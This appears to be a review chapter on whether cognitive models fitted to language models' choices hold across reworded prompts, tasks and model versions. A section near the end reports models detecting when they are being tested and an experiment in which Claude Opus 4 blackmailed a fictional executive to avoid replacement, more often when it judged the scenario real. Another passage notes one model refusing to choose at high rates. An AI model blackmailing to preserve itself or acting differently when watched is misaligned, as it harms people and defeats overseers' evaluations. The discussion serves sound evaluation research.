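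## Whether fitted models hold for new prompts, tasks and networks

Researchers usually fit a process model to one network's answers to one prompt in one task. The process model is much less useful if it fails when someone rewords the prompt, sets a different task, lets the network reason before answering, or switches to a newer version of the network. Some earlier results are discouraging. A short instruction greatly changed the fitted weights for polite speech, and the program that models people's rock-paper-scissors play predicted every language model's play worse than that language model's own program did.

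### Repeating the same experiment

Testing whether a parameter transfers to a new experiment is of little use if the parameter changes when researchers repeat the same one. Psychologists call agreement between repeated sessions test-retest reliability, and agreement between differently worded versions of a test parallel-forms reliability. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that language models need retesting even at a sampling temperature of zero, because rounding errors and unannounced updates can change their answers.

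Sampling settings can greatly affect how repeatable estimates are. *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026) estimated loss aversion, herding and similar tendencies at four temperatures. At temperatures up to 0.7, the standard deviation of an estimate was less than 15% of its mean, but at 1.0, the default for most models, it was 30% to 45%. A loss-aversion estimate of 2 would typically vary by less than 0.3 at the lower temperatures and by as much as 0.9 at 1.0. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) concludes that the settings with the most repeatable scores may be the least like ordinary use.

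In the gold-hunting game with two planets, Wang and colleagues found that the fitted learning rates were highly repeatable. The reliability of the inverse temperature $\beta$ was close to zero when the planets were equally good, but only because nearly every estimate was at the limit of 5, which left no differences to measure. Only Gemini at a sampling temperature of 2.0, when one planet was better, was clearly below that limit. Its $\beta$ dropped to 0.93, and it switched planets after about half its losses. The weights had not changed, so $\beta$ describes the network together with its sampling setting. The model also left out any tendency to repeat choices, so its learning rates could be misleading even though they were repeatable.

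Psychological questionnaires also give fairly repeatable results. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine language models seven questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and in English. A classifier trained on some of the sessions identified which model had produced the answers in another session with 81% to 83% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. When the classifier was trained on one language and tested on the other, its accuracy was at most 78%. Language also affected whether the models answered. Kimi-K2 gave no valid answer to 34% of the English items and 6% of the Chinese ones.

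### Rewording the prompt

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered language models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens, worth 10 on average, and a sure amount between 5 and 15. The sure amount at which a network switches from the gamble is its certainty equivalent. Because the sure amounts were whole numbers, a network that maximised its expected winnings would have a measured certainty equivalent of about 9.5. A lower figure means more caution. The researchers then changed details that should not matter, such as the order of the options.

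Swapping the options changed Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent by 0.95 tokens, and showing all the sure amounts in one prompt instead of one at a time changed it by 1.46 tokens. Neither change affected GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6.

Mikaelson and colleagues doubt that this stability reflects a settled attitude to risk. A network that multiplies 20 by 0.5 and compares the result with the sure amount will get the same answer in any order. Networks were also stable in some scenarios where they were cautious, such as one where a bad outcome would close a bridge and the prompt suggested a single obvious rule, never to risk the closure. They were less stable when the prompt left it unclear whether to maximise a quantity or be cautious. This comparison rests on only three scenarios of each kind, but it suggests that a fitted model will still hold for reworded prompts when the network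 has one clear rule to apply.

Other results only partly fit this pattern. In the card-drawing task, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o kept choosing the two good decks under every variant of the prompt. By contrast, *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) tried 30 prompt variations on five cognitive tasks and found that wording alone could reverse which of two language models did better. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) presented gambles in three conditions. Kimi K2.5 accepted 94% of the gambles worth more than the sure option and 10% of those worth less in the "single" condition, 74% and 26% in the "memory" condition, and 82% and 2% in the "joint" condition. A single noise parameter could not describe all three conditions.

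### Changing the task

A new task can break even a model that survives rewording. Economists often describe attitudes to risk with a power function, in which an amount $x$ has utility $x^{\rho}$ and a $\rho$ below 1 means caution. Suppose a gamble pays \$5 or \$15 with equal chances, and $\rho$ is 0.5. The sure amount with the same utility is

$$\left(\frac{\sqrt{5}+\sqrt{15}}{2}\right)^2 \approx 9.33$$

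which is 6.7% less than the gamble's average of \$10. The function predicts the same percentage at any scale, so a network with this utility would accept \$9.33 million in place of a gamble between \$5 million and \$15 million.

Mikaelson and colleagues tested gambles of this shape with averages from \$10 to \$10 million. Opus 5 gave up about 5% of the average at the lowest stakes and about 15% at the highest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share rose from zero to about 8% over the same range, although rewording had hardly affected it in the token game. No single value of $\rho$ can produce either pattern. A researcher who fitted the function to small bets would underestimate how cautious these networks are with large ones.

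Caution also depended on who would receive the winnings. Opus 5's certainty equivalent was 9.10 tokens when it chose for itself and 7.98 when it chose for a person, and Kimi K3's fell from 9.60 to 7.76, while GPT-5.6 Sol's stayed at 9.50. But GPT-5.6 Sol, like Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, was strongly risk-averse when it managed a teachers' pension fund. Opus 5 justified its choice by noting that the fund owed fixed pensions, so a shortfall would do more harm than a surplus would do good. If that is the real reason, the caution comes from facts about pensions, and a risk parameter fitted to this choice would be of little use for predicting the network's other choices.

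The format of the information can matter as much as the subject. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 language models the same gambles in two forms, one stating the probabilities and the other listing 20 or 100 past payouts. They fitted a version of prospect theory to the choices in each form. The table shows the inverse temperature $\beta$ for gains and the correlation between the fitted model's predictions and held-out choices.

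| | $\beta$, stated odds | $\beta$, past payouts | Correlation, stated odds | Correlation, past payouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1,000 | 460 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 832 | 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 221 | 4.8 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 181 | 11 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 205 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, and the same kind of cognitive model predicts their choices well whether the prompt gives stated odds or past payouts. Their changes in $\beta$ probably mean very little, since choices are close to deterministic at either value. For the other three, which are conversational models, $\beta$ drops so far that a fit to stated odds would badly overestimate how consistently they choose when given past payouts.

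The other parameters are even harder to interpret, because the study used only three pairs of gambles. When Ge and colleagues fitted people's choices with a different version of the equations, the exponent on payoffs changed from 0.87 to 0.04, which implies that people were extremely cautious rather than nearly risk-neutral. Both versions fitted about equally well. We can't expect a parameter that depends this much on the form of the equations to transfer to a new task.

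### One network, two models

Some networks need a different model when they reason before answering. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used 9,831 problems from a study of human gambling choices. When GPT-4o chose for itself and answered immediately, its choices correlated at 0.29 with the option of higher expected value. With a chain of thought, the correlation rose to 0.93. For Llama 3 70B, it rose from 0.31 to 0.84. The correlation for people was 0.48.

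The rule of choosing the higher expected value therefore describes GPT-4o well with reasoning and badly without it. To study the case without reasoning, Liu and colleagues fitted 18 models of human choice to GPT-4's predictions of what other people would choose. The best was a mixture that weighted outcomes by their probabilities in most cases and ignored the probabilities in the rest. The claim that language models sometimes ignore probabilities comes from these predictions about other people, so it may not apply to the choices the models make for themselves.

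The sharp difference between modes is now partly a difference between networks. In Ge and colleagues' study, the choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of an expected-value maximiser, while the correlations for their conversational counterparts were below 0.5. Asking for an explanation changed the choices of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 very little. Pairs of open-weight networks showed a similar split between versions with and without training in mathematical reasoning, and Ge and colleagues think this training is the main cause.

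Newer networks may also do well without written reasoning. Mikaelson and colleagues turned it off for a series of OpenAI models in at least half of the conditions, and averaged over the rest. GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57, while GPT-5.1 reached 9.29 and GPT-5.6 reached 9.49, almost exactly the risk-neutral value. For this gamble, one fitted model may now be enough to describe answers both with and without written reasoning. But the gamble only requires halving 20, and many of Liu and colleagues' gambles were harder. In the task with four coloured buttons, GPT-5 still used evidence much better with extended reasoning than without it. Testing GPT-5.6 on the harder gambles with immediate answers would show whether the gap has closed or remains on more difficult problems.

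### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A tired speaker may garble a sentence without having forgotten any grammar. Ku and colleagues apply the distinction to language models, whose failures may come from how a question is phrased or how the model is evaluated rather than from a missing ability. GPT-4o's choices when it reasons first show that it can compare expected values. A cognitive model fitted to its immediate answers describes GPT-4o's performance under that condition and would be a poor guide to its competence.

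When a fit changes with the prompt, the network may be following the same process with more noise, or it may have switched to another process. Suppose option A pays \$10 with probability 0.8 and option B pays \$50 with probability 0.1, and both otherwise pay nothing. A is worth \$8 on average and B \$5, so a network that compares these averages would usually choose A. More noise would bring its choices closer to an even split. A network that ignored the probabilities and averaged the two possible payouts would value A at \$5 and B at \$25, so it would reliably choose B. To distinguish these explanations, researchers can fit one model in which only the noise changes between prompts and another in which the weights on probabilities change too, then check which better predicts new choices.

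Researchers can overstate a model's competence by blaming its failures on the prompt, but a prompt may also supply the ability it is supposed to reveal. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had language models play an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. One prompt asked for a choice, while a second asked the model to predict the employer's move, and the prediction determined the best reply. The second prompt raised GPT-4.1's average payoff from 18.5 to 27.8, about the same as people's, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 14.2 to 22.4.

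Sohail and colleagues conclude that the prompt induced more sophisticated reasoning about the opponent. That is plausible for GPT-4.1, which predicted the employer's moves better than chance. But Gemini's payoff also rose, even though its predictions were worse than chance. Payoffs were higher in groups that switched moves more often, so the prompt may have helped Gemini just by making it less repetitive. The results show how well the models used the half of a strategy that the researchers had given them, but not whether they would have found it on their own.

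### Later versions of a network

Small updates seem to preserve most fitted parameters. *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* reports a correlation of 0.94 between the parameters of two GPT-4o versions released two months apart, and 0.87 between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. These correlations may overstate how stable the parameters are. Loss aversion is usually around 2, while a herding rate cannot exceed 1, so if the study correlated the raw values, such differences in scale could produce a high correlation even if every parameter had changed noticeably.

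Larger steps between model versions can change behaviour a great deal, and not always in the same direction. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) compared older and newer language models from 2023 and 2024 on classic questions about biases. On six questions about preferences, Claude 2 gave the typical human answer once and Claude 3 Opus gave it four times. On ten questions about beliefs, which have correct answers, Gemini 1.0 Pro was right twice and Gemini 1.5 Pro was right every time. OpenAI's models moved towards risk neutrality in the token game rather than towards more human-like attitudes to risk, though the two studies asked different questions.

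Not all developers' models have followed the same pattern as OpenAI's. Mikaelson and colleagues found that Opus 5 remained sensitive to context and often cautious, and that its successor, Opus 5.5, refused to choose at very high rates. A model of how Opus 5 weighs gambles cannot predict choices that Opus 5.5 refuses to make. Researchers therefore need to record the exact version they tested and repeat the fit after an update.

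### Stand-ins that match until the data change

Researchers usually guard against a model that fits by accident by testing it on held-out data, but those data normally come from the same task. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed that such tests can be misleading. They trained small transformers to complete sequences of nested brackets, such as `([]{})`. To close a bracket correctly, a network has to find the most recent one that is still open. The researchers then simplified the numbers that control the network's attention and used the simplified network as a stand-in for the original.

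With these numbers reduced to four dimensions, the stand-in made nearly all the same predictions as the original network on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect but the stand-in often disagreed with it, so someone who studied only the stand-in would have underestimated what the network had learned.

Another simplification, which failed in the opposite direction, made the network attend only to the highest-scoring bracket, much like a rule that a person might write down. The simplified network matched the original on new patterns. When brackets were nested more deeply than in training, it did slightly better than the original, which was only about 75% accurate, so a simple rule can hide a network's weaknesses. Simplified versions of larger networks trained on Java code also matched the originals less closely on other programming languages than on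 Java.

A follow-up, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), suggests one reason. Simplifications usually keep the directions in which a network's activity varies most, and easy features can account for most of that variation. In one small network, keeping two directions preserved an easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on a harder one stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four.

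Friedman and colleagues built their stand-ins from the network's own internals. A process model fitted only to outputs is less constrained, so there is at least as much reason to test it on new kinds of data. A learning rule fitted to slot machines that pay half a dollar or nothing could be tested with payouts of other sizes, or by suddenly making the better machine the worse one. The Bayesian model of the urn task could be tested on balls from urns that were not in the training set, which Wurgaft and colleagues left for later work.

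### When the network can tell it is a test

A prompt that lists slot-machine payouts looks little like a customer's request, and networks can detect such differences fairly well. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked language models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

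A network may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In an experiment that Anthropic published the same year, Claude Opus 4 could blackmail a fictional executive who planned to replace it. It did so in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in 7% of the runs where it wrote that it was probably being tested. This does not prove that the suspicion prevented the blackmail, because both could depend on how the model read the scenario. Still, the difference is large enough to cast doubt on whether test results predict behaviour in real use.

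If the network treats every trial as a test, a process model's parameter for the effect of being tested is not identifiable, because the data include no trials without that effect. The estimates of the other parameters then include it, so the model can fit the data perfectly and still fail in ordinary use. More data from the same experiment would not help.

Researchers can vary how real the stakes seem. Mikaelson and colleagues told networks that their tokens would determine, for instance, how much computing hardware an AI system would receive. Of the 20 reliable changes in behaviour, 18 were towards caution. But the networks might have responded to the promised hardware as just part of the test, and the researchers do not claim to know whether they did. Records of networks' choices during actual work would be better evidence, but comparable choices are much harder to find there.

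### Are human concepts the right ones?

Most models fitted so far use concepts developed to describe people, such as risk aversion and optimism. When such a model fails to transfer, its parameters may need adjusting, or the concepts may be wrong for networks.

One side of this dispute holds that models of people can reasonably be applied to networks trained on human text. To predict what people write, a network has to capture many regularities in how they think, and GPT-4 appears to have captured some of them. Ku and colleagues found that its probability judgements about related events are inconsistent in much the same ways as people's. For both, repeated judgements of the same event vary most when the probability is neither very high nor very low.

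John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in 2025 that existing words are not enough to understand AI. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, so a familiar word may wrongly suggest that the two share a concept. They propose inventing words for the machine's concepts and for human concepts that people want to teach it. As a demonstration, they taught a language model new words that controlled the length and variety of its replies.

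Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, supports part of this argument. Lin mainly addresses researchers who replace human participants with language models, and objects that similar answers do not show a shared mechanism, because people and networks differ so much in training and architecture. Lin also points to trivial changes in wording that alter a network's answers but would not affect a person's. This second objection is weaker for some of the newest networks, at least on simple gambles.

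Testing transfer is one way to compare the two views. Human-derived concepts would gain support if a parameter such as loss aversion, fitted in one task, predicted a network's choices in quite different tasks better than a purely statistical summary of its earlier choices. This advantage should also hold after rewording and in more than one network. The risk parameters above mostly fail this test. The rule of choosing the option with the higher expected value transfers better. People invented this rule, but it describes reasoning models much better than it describes people.

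The case for new concepts would be stronger if researchers found a regularity that human-derived models miss and that predicts behaviour across tasks. McCoy and colleagues found that, across several tasks, language models make fewer errors when the right answer is a common piece of text. This is a good candidate, but ordinary English was enough to describe it. To show that new words are necessary, Hewitt and colleagues would need a concept that people can learn from examples of a network's behaviour and then use to predict new behaviour more accurately than they could with any description in existing words.
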